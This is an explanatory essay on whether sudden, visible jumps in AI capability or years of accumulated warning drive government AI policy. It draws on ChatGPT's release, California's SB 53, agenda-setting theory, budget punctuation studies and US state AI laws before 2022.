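# Do capability jumps or years of warning drive AI policy?

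## What does it mean to say that capability jumps drive AI policy?

AI policy is whatever governments do about artificial intelligence, such as holding hearings, drafting bills, passing laws, funding research and computers, and sending ministers to summits. Governments were doing some of this by the late 2010s, and they did much more after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. One common explanation is that politicians reacted to seeing AI do something they had not known it could do. Another is that policy activity was already growing and would have increased without ChatGPT.

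OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", free to anyone with a web browser (OpenAI, 2022). It answered typed questions and follow-ups in ordinary prose. Within five days it had over a million users (TIME, 2023).

Much of the policy that followed concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the term is awkward to use in a law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper that helped shape the term, notes that nobody can reliably predict which models will have dangerous abilities. It suggests training computation as a first way to identify them. California later took this approach in SB 53, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law also requires a state department to review every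 year whether the definition still fits. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI governance documents.

### The claim and its rival

The claim that capability jumps drive AI policy means that, without visible jumps in AI capability, the same number of calendar years would have produced much less AI policy. Stated this way, the claim could be false, whereas a looser version can be supported just by noting that hearings followed ChatGPT's release. If the claim is right, a large part of the hearings, bills and laws from late 2022 to late 2026 would not have happened if the technology had improved slowly, with no release or demonstration that made AI suddenly look more capable. If nine tenths of them would have happened anyway, the claim is wrong. Between those two outcomes, people will disagree about what counts as "much less", and no available method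 gives a precise figure.

A capability jump, or capability shock, here means a sudden rise in what policymakers believe AI can do, usually after a release or demonstration. A company can therefore build a far stronger model in private without causing a shock, and a modest advance may cause a large one if everybody can try it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the ChatGPT launch as a focusing event, meaning a sudden, widely noticed event that draws attention to an issue, and attributes much of its force to the free web page. Perception also seems to have mattered a great deal in Britain. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, after the prominent releases of late 2022 and early 2023.

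The opposing, elapsed-time view is that officials learn, institutions grow, and rules follow, whether or not anything dramatic happens. On this view, a legislature sets up an advisory council that reports each year, staff come to know the subject, somebody drafts a bill, and some years later there is a statute. Parts of this process existed before ChatGPT. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) describes an Alabama council on AI that must send the governor yearly recommendations, and reports that legislators in seventeen states introduced AI bills or resolutions in 2022.

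China supplies a neater example. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", roughly the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. As Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* points out, this was days before ChatGPT. Whatever moved the regulator, it was not that product. (It could still have been an earlier shock, such as the first convincing face-swapped videos, so the case counts against ChatGPT as the cause more than it counts against shocks in general.)

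The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view related to the elapsed-time view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effects on society. Benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to step in. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will usually have time to act. The dispute here is over whether governments use that time.

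The two views predict different patterns of policy activity. If years of warning drive policy, activity should rise through the quiet years as well as the exciting ones, and laws should trace back to processes that began before any famous release. If capability jumps drive policy, activity should stay low and then rise suddenly. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a hand-built list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, which averaged 0.15 a month before ChatGPT and 1.00 a month after it. This looks like a sudden rise, but two averages cannot distinguish that from growth that was already accelerating. The post's statistical tests also could not settle whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, laws and capabilities all rise together.

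Surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's release have a similar problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. This design is good for detecting a change in officials' views but much weaker for explaining one, because a change could reflect ChatGPT's release or anything else that happened during the year between surveys.

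A capability jump also doesn't necessarily get politicians' attention in every country. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards and finds that academics led the AI debate, while politicians were relatively silent even after ChatGPT's release. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and newspaper opinion pieces are weak evidence of what a government is doing. Still, Sweden could be a counterexample if the claim that capability jumps drive policy is meant to apply to governments in general.

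### Attention, proposals and binding rules

"AI policy" covers actions that take governments very different amounts of effort, and capability jumps may drive only some of them.

Attention covers hearings, witnesses, debates and mentions in legislative records. For example, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that 102 witnesses appeared at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2025.

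Proposals are bills, drafts and consultations that do not yet bind anyone, such as California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have created a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Binding rules are enacted laws, regulations and orders that someone must obey. One example is SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the larger developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

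An event can raise attention without changing binding rules because each step from attention to law is harder than the one before. A committee chair can call a hearing within weeks and make few enemies. A single legislator can introduce a bill. A law needs majorities and a signature, and the people who lose out from it organise. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, adds that timing is a problem especially for rules against future dangers. These rules impose paperwork and reporting duties at once, but their benefit is that a disaster does not happen some years later, so nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime. Leicht judged that in the first two years after ChatGPT, safety advocates had won a great deal of awareness but few lasting measures, and had helped to create an experienced opposition that would not need time to assemble before the next fight. On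 that account, a burst of attention can make a later law harder to pass.

Rishi Sunak's change of mind shows how widely the levels of policy response can differ. As British prime minister, he convened the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, during the boom that ChatGPT had set off. Two years later, out of office, he told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Britain in 2023 is a strong case of policy responding to capability if summits count as policy, but the summit is not enough evidence if only statutes count.

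SB 53 is harder to classify because the evidence supports both explanations. The law came 34 months after ChatGPT, following a vetoed bill and a June 2025 report by an expert working group, and the Assembly's analysts described it as much narrower than SB 1047. We would expect this pattern from slow institutional learning. But in the act's opening findings, the legislature cited advances in model capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. Without those advances, the working group might have had nothing to study.

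Counts at any of these levels also mix policies that restrain AI with policies that promote it or loosen existing rules. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) records that in autumn 2025 Newsom signed a bill delaying California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026. A tally of enacted AI laws would count that delay as another law. Promoting AI can also be expensive. Stanford HAI puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, and finds that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

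AI policy can change direction without any drop in activity, so more activity does not mean more safety. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and how Washington later began treating rules as obstacles. The best-known trackers would not show such a change, since they mostly count laws and strategies, and the LessWrong post found no agreed standard for adequate AI governance.

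### The other candidates

Capability shocks have to compete with six other explanations:

- Elapsed time, in the sense already given: years in which officials could learn and prepare.
- The spread of use. As more people and firms rely on AI, more voters and lobbies acquire a stake in the rules. The effect could be weak, though. Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*, warn that many uses become ordinary before regulators or the public notice them.
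- Harms, such as police wrongly identifying suspects through facial recognition. In other industries, medicines and nuclear power among them, serious regulation has often followed a disaster.
- Expert warnings. About six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.
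- Foreign competition. The LessWrong post argues that part of the reason for President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, was to get ahead of Chinese and European regulators.
- The political calendar: elections, changes of government, the end of a legislative session. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an appeal by OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants Congress to pass safety requirements before it adjourns, a deadline that has nothing to do with what any model can do.

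These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. ChatGPT, the extinction statement and Biden's order all came within twelve months, and Best and colleagues list the chatbot, self-driving cars and facial-recognition errors together as what got the public's attention. Some of the candidates may not be rival explanations. If experts got a hearing in 2023 only because ChatGPT had made their warnings believable, then the warnings were part of how ChatGPT affected policy, and crediting them separately would count one cause twice. The same problem appears within a single document by Lehane. Besides the congressional deadline, it announces OpenAI's support for California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to endorse, and attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. A company has its own reasons for choosing an explanation, so this is decent evidence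 that people in the policy debate find the capability explanation persuasive, but weaker evidence that it is true.

Existing law also affects how quickly governments respond. Italy reacted to ChatGPT within months because its regulator could use data-protection powers it already held, while the EU needed years to finish a new AI law. The speed of a response may therefore depend more on existing legal powers than on the size of the capability jump.

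### Why the answer matters

People make plans that depend on whether capability jumps or years of warning drive AI policy. Those who expect very advanced AI in 2045 rather than 2027 often expect governments to be better prepared for it, and may worry less as a result. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough, sets out this reasoning. It compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that governments in the later worlds will have had more time to become aware of the danger that AI systems seize control from people, and to increase spending against it.

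This argument depends only partly on how much time passes. Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly in the later worlds once the research is automated, and officials to have better AI tools by then. But the claim that more years bring more awareness is the elapsed-time view, and it is weaker if years alone do little. After eighteen extra years without a visible jump, governments might be little better prepared than when they began. Their preparedness would then depend on what happened during those years and whether anybody outside the laboratories could see it.

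Expectations about how governments will respond affect estimates of the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an eight-week debate between eleven specialists worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. It took place in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released its stronger model GPT-4. Six of the worried group lowered their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and three of the six gave the reaction of policymakers and society as the reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, and another, who had not really included regulation in the original forecast, went from 21% to 18%. Three people are too few to show how governments behave, but these three knew the field well and the political response still surprised them. If that response was short-lived, they should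 now be somewhat less reassured by it.

The answer also affects when to push for laws. If policy moves mainly in short windows when stuck proposals can suddenly pass, the years between them are best used to draft bills and build expert agencies. Leicht recommends roughly this, and thinks advocates devoted too much of the first window to binding rules. The advice depends on smaller harms coming before the large ones and opening further windows. Leicht accepts that the case is less persuasive if AI goes from harmless to dangerous in one jump, without warning.

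## Why would governments respond to sudden events more than to slow trends?

A government can know about a problem for years, do almost nothing, and then pass a major law within months. Political scientists were using policy windows to explain this decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. They attribute the pattern largely to officials having far more information than they have time to think about.

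Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, note that agencies, lobbyists and think tanks all have reasons to press information on the US Congress. Legislators watch a few indicators and neglect the rest until something forces them to look. An ideal legislator would instead combine all these sources into something like an index, weight each by its reliability and relevance, and adjust policy a little whenever the index moved. Jones and Baumgartner's example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. Officials had plenty of information pointing to problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared. A slow trend rarely produces anything like those photographs. Each year's figures look much like the previous year's, and legislators usually have something more urgent to deal with.

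### Public interest rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave an early account of this in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only some experts or interest groups worry about a bad condition. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the present arrangement. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and interest declines. After that, the issue stays in the background and revives from time to time.

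Downs observed that American attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment had. He also thought the agencies and programmes set up during a surge of interest almost always outlast it, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than it did before.

Downs offered examples but no measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity after the peak was on average 66% higher than before it. Peters and Hogwood also compared twelve areas with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, a decade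 later in four, and a decade earlier only in social welfare.

This is reasonable support for the claim that a surge leaves institutions in place, but the 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. The five areas exclude housing, which also peaked in the 1940s and was no busier afterwards, but include education, whose busiest decade came at the end of the data. Decades are also a coarse unit, so a new agency in the same decade as a surge of concern could have come several years before it.

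If AI follows Downs's cycle, attention should surge after a dramatic event and fall as the costs of regulation become clear, but some offices created during the surge should remain. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and don't stay exciting. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well so far. Facial recognition leads to the wrongful arrest of a few people, while a great many find chatbots useful. AI fits the third condition poorly because companies keep releasing new models, any of which could revive interest, so we might expect several surges.

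### A proposal has to be ready

A law needs more than attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that three "streams" have to come together. Officials must recognise a problem. A workable proposal must exist, usually because specialists have been developing it for years. The politics must also be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests. The streams run largely independently, and a policy window opens when they meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe such windows as often fleeting.

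Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that people may need to work out solutions before officials take an interest, since attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. They write that many windows for major change open, but most close unused.

Kingdon relied mainly on 247 interviews held between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. The interviews covered health and transport policy in Washington. In a student paper on MIT's course website, Mowl reports that crises mattered more in transport than in health. Mowl also reports that personal experiences and powerful symbols mostly reinforced concerns policymakers already had, and seldom put an issue on the agenda by themselves.

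Interviews are good evidence of how insiders understood their work but weaker evidence of what caused what, because people find it easy to tell a story about a bill that passed and may have forgotten the chances that came to nothing. The framework also fits almost any law in hindsight, since almost every law that passed had a problem, a proposal and enough votes.

Still, it gives a usable prediction about AI. After the same release, governments that already had a draft law and a majority for it should legislate first. Those without a draft should mostly hold hearings and set up working groups, and many will lose their chance to legislate before they have a bill to vote on.

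### Which events get a response

Kingdon wrote that problems often "need a little push" to get officials' attention (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The push can come from a statistic, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event such as a disaster. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) was the first full study of focusing events. He compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tried to explain why only some disasters change policy.

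Governments respond more to sudden events partly because an event changes who is winning an existing argument. Birkland developed this idea in a 1998 article on how focusing events mobilise groups and shift the balance of power between them. An industry that could easily keep safety rules off the agenda before an oil spill has to defend itself in public afterwards, against opponents who now have pictures of the spill. Bills on oil spill liability had been failing in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill helped end the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

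Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describe focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and add that they work differently across policy areas and over time. A chatbot launch is sudden, but it doesn't cause the immediate destruction of a disaster, and most of the harms that worried people in 2023 were ones that might come later. Scholars who call ChatGPT's release a focusing event are therefore stretching a concept that Birkland developed for disasters. This may be fair, since focusing events can also matter by revealing possible future harms, but evidence from hurricanes and oil spills applies only partly to AI.

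Deegan (2003), in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, observes that policy after extreme events often concentrates on response and relief and gives less attention to preparing for the next event. The equivalent for AI would be a rush of rules about what the latest product had visibly done, such as helping students cheat, and few about systems not yet built.

### Pressure that builds up

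The explanations so far treat slow trends only as something officials overlook. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave them a larger role in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which brought punctuated equilibrium into the study of policy. According to *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006), politics is mostly stable, with small adjustments and occasional large departures from the past. In stable periods, a small community of committees, agencies and interest groups runs each issue by shared habits. Policy changes fast when people come to see the issue differently and other institutions take it up. The 1993 book supported this with long histories of particular issues, including nuclear power.

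Jones and Baumgartner later explained why the bursts are so large. A government responds fully to a signal only if the signal is strong enough to overcome obstacles such as the need to notice the problem, bargain over it and get past people who can block a decision. Weaker signals get a partial response or none. The part that officials ignore adds to the next period's signal, and the total grows until it crosses a threshold and the government makes a large correction all at once. The pressure can also "blow over" if later news points the other way and cancels it.

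Jones and Baumgartner tested this with budgets. If changes in spending reflected the sum of many separate influences, none much more important than the others, then by the central limit theorem they would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most changes would be moderate, and very large ones would be extremely rare. Jones and Baumgartner plotted the yearly percentage changes, adjusted for inflation, in categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the changes were tiny, fewer were moderate, and far more were huge.

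The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value usually means a sharper peak and fatter tails. In one simulation, Jones and Baumgartner added up five random indicators with non-normal distributions, weighting them equally, and got a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly the normal value. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, as an official focused on one indicator might, kurtosis rose to 5.65. In another simulation, they ran normally distributed signals through a system with a high threshold for a million periods. Kurtosis reached about 371, and the resulting distribution looked much like that of the real budget, though the real one was more extreme. With no friction, kurtosis returned to 3.

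The budget pattern is well established. Researchers have found it in British, German and Danish budgets and in Texas school districts, although Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about how best to measure the tails. The pattern is weaker evidence for the threshold, because Jones and Baumgartner's own simulation with unequal weights produced fat tails without one. Their claim that the outside world can't explain the pattern also depends on many influences being of similar size, which is doubtful when a single cause, such as a world war, can overwhelm the rest.

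Looking only at yearly changes could hide gradual movement. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) checked for this in the US data, which now covered 3,699 yearly changes up to 2014. They picked out runs of four or more years in which a budget kept moving in the same direction, and these runs contained almost 65% of the changes. If gradual change were smooth, the changes inside the runs should have been closer to a normal distribution. Instead, budgets that moved in one direction for years still tended to move in lurches. On a version of kurtosis that runs from 0 to 1, where a normal distribution has 0.123, changes inside the runs scored 0.584 and the others 0.574.

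Segal and Baumgartner also give an example in which the years between crises mattered. The US Food and Drug Administration gained major powers in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed patients, and again in 1962, after the thalidomide tragedy. In between, the agency built up its staff and its scientific case for stricter rules. Without that work, thalidomide might have led to a much worse law, or to none.

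If AI policy follows this pattern, it should lag behind the technology for years and then change by more than the latest event seems to justify. The lag should be longer for laws than for hearings. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) studied several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, and found that friction increases at later stages of the policy process in all three countries. US policy may now be less stable between large changes, however. Lewallen (2024) argues in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* that changes in Congress since the 1990s have disrupted the earlier pattern of small policy changes, by bringing more partisanship into specialised policy areas and making it easier for majority leaders to enact their agenda.

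Nobody can run the budget test on AI policy yet, because it needs hundreds of observations and most governments have been making AI policy for only about ten years. One steep rise in a chart of AI bills therefore cannot show that the theory is right.

### A worked example

To model stored-up pressure, suppose the gap between the problems AI creates and the policy that deals with them starts at zero and grows by 1 each year. Officials perceive only a share of it, *v*, which is larger when AI's capabilities are more visible to outsiders. They act when the gap they perceive reaches 4. After *t* years they perceive a gap of *v* × *t*, so they act in year 4/*v*.

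With *v* at 0.2, officials act after 20 years, even without a dramatic event. Now suppose a capability shock raises *v* to 0.8 and *v* stays there.

| Year of the shock | Perceived gap just before | Perceived gap just after | Year officials act | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | – | – | 20 | – |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5 | 15 |

A shock produces immediate action only when the gap has already grown large enough. In year 8, the shock takes the perceived gap well past the threshold of 4, and officials act at once. In year 3, the same shock leaves the perceived gap below the threshold, and officials wait two more years. Even officials who could see everything (*v* = 1) would not act before year 4.

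This makes it harder to separate the effect of capability jumps from that of elapsed time. An observer in year 10 of the second case would be right to say that the shock caused the policy, because without it there would still be no policy. But the same shock five years earlier would have produced no immediate response, and by year 20 the government would have acted anyway. Whether policy "would have happened without the jump" therefore depends partly on the year someone asks.

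In the last column, the early shock brings action forward by 15 years and the late one by only 12, even though the early shock seems to fail. Counting only the laws passed within a few months of a release would therefore miss the larger effect.

That result depends on officials continuing to pay attention. Suppose Downs is right and interest fades, so that *v* falls back to 0.2 after one year. The shock in year 8 still works, because officials act immediately. But the shock in year 3 no longer has any effect. The perceived gap has reached only 3.2 by year 4, when attention fades, so the government waits until year 20 to act. A short burst of attention therefore leads to action only if the gap is already large or a draft law makes acting easier.

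Different kinds of policy can also have different thresholds. If a hearing needs a perceived gap of only 1, the shock in year 3 leads to hearings immediately and a law two years later. To an observer, this would look like a burst of attention followed by slow, ordinary lawmaking, even though the same shock brought both the hearings and the law forward.

The example is simplified. In practice, the gap doesn't grow at a steady rate, and a new model can widen it while also making it easier to see. Officials may overestimate what AI can do, which amounts to a *v* above 1, and act too early or too harshly. Some of the gap may close without new policy if companies fix a fault themselves. Nobody knows the threshold for any government. The arithmetic shows only that shocks and accumulated years can work together, and isn't evidence that they did in the case of AI.

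### Naming the event afterwards

The main objection to this reasoning is that it can be circular. Every year brings many sudden events, and governments ignore most of them. If scholars call an event "focusing" only after a policy change has followed it, then "focusing events change policy" is true by definition and explains nothing. Deegan comes close to raising this problem by calling extreme events only "potential" focusing events and noting some debate about how a potential one becomes an actual one.

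People can use similar reasoning to defend the other ideas against any evidence. They can say the window was open whenever a bill passes and closed whenever one fails. They can also say that enough pressure had built up if a government acts after a shock, and too little if it doesn't. The gap is known in advance in the worked example, but in real cases people tend to infer it from the outcome.

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to choose the events before looking at what governments did next. Birkland and Schwaeble's description is a good start, because an observer can judge whether an event is sudden, rare and harmful without knowing about later laws. For capability shocks, the researcher could use facts recorded at the time, such as how far a system surpassed earlier ones, how many people tried it in the first weeks, and how much news coverage it got. The researcher also has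 to say beforehand which response would count and by when, for example more hearings within six months or a binding rule within three years. Otherwise, almost any later law could be attributed to almost any earlier release.

Stored-up pressure needs its own measure, also taken before the event. Bills that stalled in committee and expert recommendations that nobody acted on could serve as rough measures. If the threshold account is right, governments should respond faster to a jump of a given size where more of these had accumulated. Equally fast responses regardless of the accumulation would count against the account.

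Above all, the list must include capability jumps even if governments did nothing in the months that followed, so AlphaGo and GPT-3 belong on it alongside ChatGPT. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016, years before most experts had expected a machine to do so. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already write fluent prose.

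## What did governments do about AI in the years before ChatGPT?

The years from 2016 to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are the best available test of the elapsed-time view. AI improved throughout, and prominent people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly about its dangers. If the elapsed-time view is right, binding rules should have built up steadily over this period.

The years before ChatGPT are an imperfect test of whether warning time alone drives policy, because they began with AlphaGo and included some alarming fake videos. Those events, as well as time, may have contributed to any policy made in that period.

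### What US officials wrote about AI

The White House published its first major reports on AI in October 2016, and federal agencies produced many more over the next four years. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy. They totalled about 2,300 pages and included strategies, technical reports, budgets and requests for public comment.

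Schiff used Kingdon's three streams to decide what to look for. In each paragraph, Schiff marked every mention of a focusing event, an indicator of a problem (such as a statistic), a policy problem or a proposed solution. Schiff classed items about economic growth, technical progress or competition with other countries as "traditional", and items about social and ethical matters, such as fairness and human rights, as "transformative". Topics like privacy and trust went into a "hybrid" group, because officials often presented them as ways of getting people to adopt AI.

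Almost 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Officials rarely brought up biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms or self-driving car crashes, though all had been in the news, and they hardly mentioned Hawking's or Musk's warnings either.

This does not mean that officials ignored events altogether. Schiff's traditional category includes victories at games and other technical advances, so a mention of AlphaGo would count. Officials mostly neglected harm. The most common "problem" in the documents was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. Just over half of the proposed solutions were calls for cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, or more skilled workers. Officials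 who notice a capability jump may just want more of the capability.

Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation did, but innovation was the main theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Schiff suggests this was partly because there were too few workable proposals. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but also doubts about whether anyone yet knew enough to write such standards. In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised a problem before specialists had a solution ready.

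Schiff did all the coding alone. Almost all the documents came from the executive branch, so the study doesn't show what moved Congress. The events that officials cite also may not be what prompted them to write. Many of the documents were responses to presidential orders. Once a president had asked for plans, agencies kept producing them without a new shock each time, which fits the elapsed-time view quite well.

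### Three federal measures

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research, supported new research institutes and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It placed hardly any duties on companies. Its supporters mainly wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, particularly of China, which had published its own national AI plan in 2017. Senators had introduced an earlier version in May 2019, so the Act seems to have come from foreign competition and ordinary, slow lawmaking.

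The Commerce Department's export controls of 7 October 2022 were much tougher. They required companies to get a licence before selling China advanced AI chips or certain chipmaking equipment. The department said China was using advanced computing to modernise its military and support surveillance. In September, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had argued for keeping as large a lead as possible in such technologies, whereas earlier policy had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

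Rising AI capability may still have mattered, since chips are only worth controlling if officials believe that large amounts of computing produce powerful AI. But officials could learn that from specialists, without a product for the public to try. The chip controls are the hardest case from this period to reconcile with the view that governments make binding AI rules only after a dramatic release.

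Three days before the controls, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five nonbinding principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the right to reach a human when an automated system fails. Biden's science advisers had proposed the idea a year earlier, citing harms from AI in areas such as hiring and policing, and then consulted the public. Accumulated harms and a change of government explain the Blueprint better than any new model does.

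### State legislatures

States had been legislating on self-driving cars, one kind of AI, for years. Nevada authorised them in 2011, and between 2017 and 2022 legislators in 47 states considered about 650 measures on them and passed about 60. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, exclude those measures and data privacy laws, and count more than 150 other state bills on AI from 2019 to 2022. Only 19 measures specifically about AI passed. Thirteen of them set up studies, built up the state's own expertise or encouraged the industry (an Alabama resolution only commended it). The other six regulated how people could use AI.

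| Year | AI measures passed | Of which regulated AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers, from the list that Jacobson and colleagues compiled, don't rise steadily. The dips may not mean that legislators lost interest, because the pandemic disrupted sessions in 2020 and a few legislatures, including that of Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd years. Still, if time alone produced rules, we would expect more than six regulatory laws in four years.

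The counts also depend heavily on what qualifies as an AI law. LexisNexis, a legal information company, reports that Colorado, Illinois, Vermont and Washington enacted general AI measures in 2022, but only Colorado has a 2022 law on the list above.

A statistical study gives more support to the elapsed-time view. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, used a broader list of 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law varied with its economy, its politics and the year. The chance rose over time and fell when unemployment or inflation was high.

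This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, since unemployment was high in 2020 and inflation was high in 2022. But the result is fragile because the model covered only about six years and used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. That makes it hard to separate the effect of inflation from that of the calendar year. Any apparent effect of the calendar year could also reflect other things that were growing, including AI's capabilities and the number of firms using it. The study is only weak evidence that waiting leads to laws.

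The laws themselves give a better idea of what moved legislators. Jacobson and colleagues read the debates behind several of them:

- In 2019, Idaho required public access to the workings of algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. A trade body for bail insurers, whose members earn less when courts release people without bail, was central to drafting the bill. After objections, the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill then passed unanimously.
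- In 2019, Illinois required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.
- In 2021, Colorado acted against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Insurance associations opposed the bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote.
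- In 2022, Colorado restricted facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the restrictions, only two witnesses opposed them, and Republicans split.

In all of these cases, legislators were dealing with a use of AI that already affected identifiable people, and they did not need to know what the newest model could do. The spread of AI into bail, hiring, insurance and policing, together with lobbying by the businesses involved, explains these laws better than capability jumps or the passage of time alone.

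AI also became a more partisan issue over time. Parinandi and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were less divided over AI than over other subjects in the early votes, but by 2022 they were more divided over AI than over the average bill. With extra years, legislators can learn about a subject, but each party can also work out which side it is on.

Lack of concern doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to regulating AI. In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues from late 2021 to early 2022, 65% of the state legislators who responded said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. If the finding is even roughly right, many legislators favoured regulation a year before ChatGPT but had more pressing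 things to do.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Two large advances in language models came during these years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. The company first released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce misleading news and spam. It released the full model that November. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. People often couldn't tell its short news articles from human ones. Developers had to apply for access and join a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021.

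It is hard to find a law or regulation anywhere that the release of GPT-2 or GPT-3 prompted. The nearest thing to a response to GPT-2 was a US House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2019, where OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified. But that hearing was mainly about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), and took place a few weeks after a doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spread online. EU governments began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021 while negotiating the AI Act, and GPT-3 may have been part of the reason.

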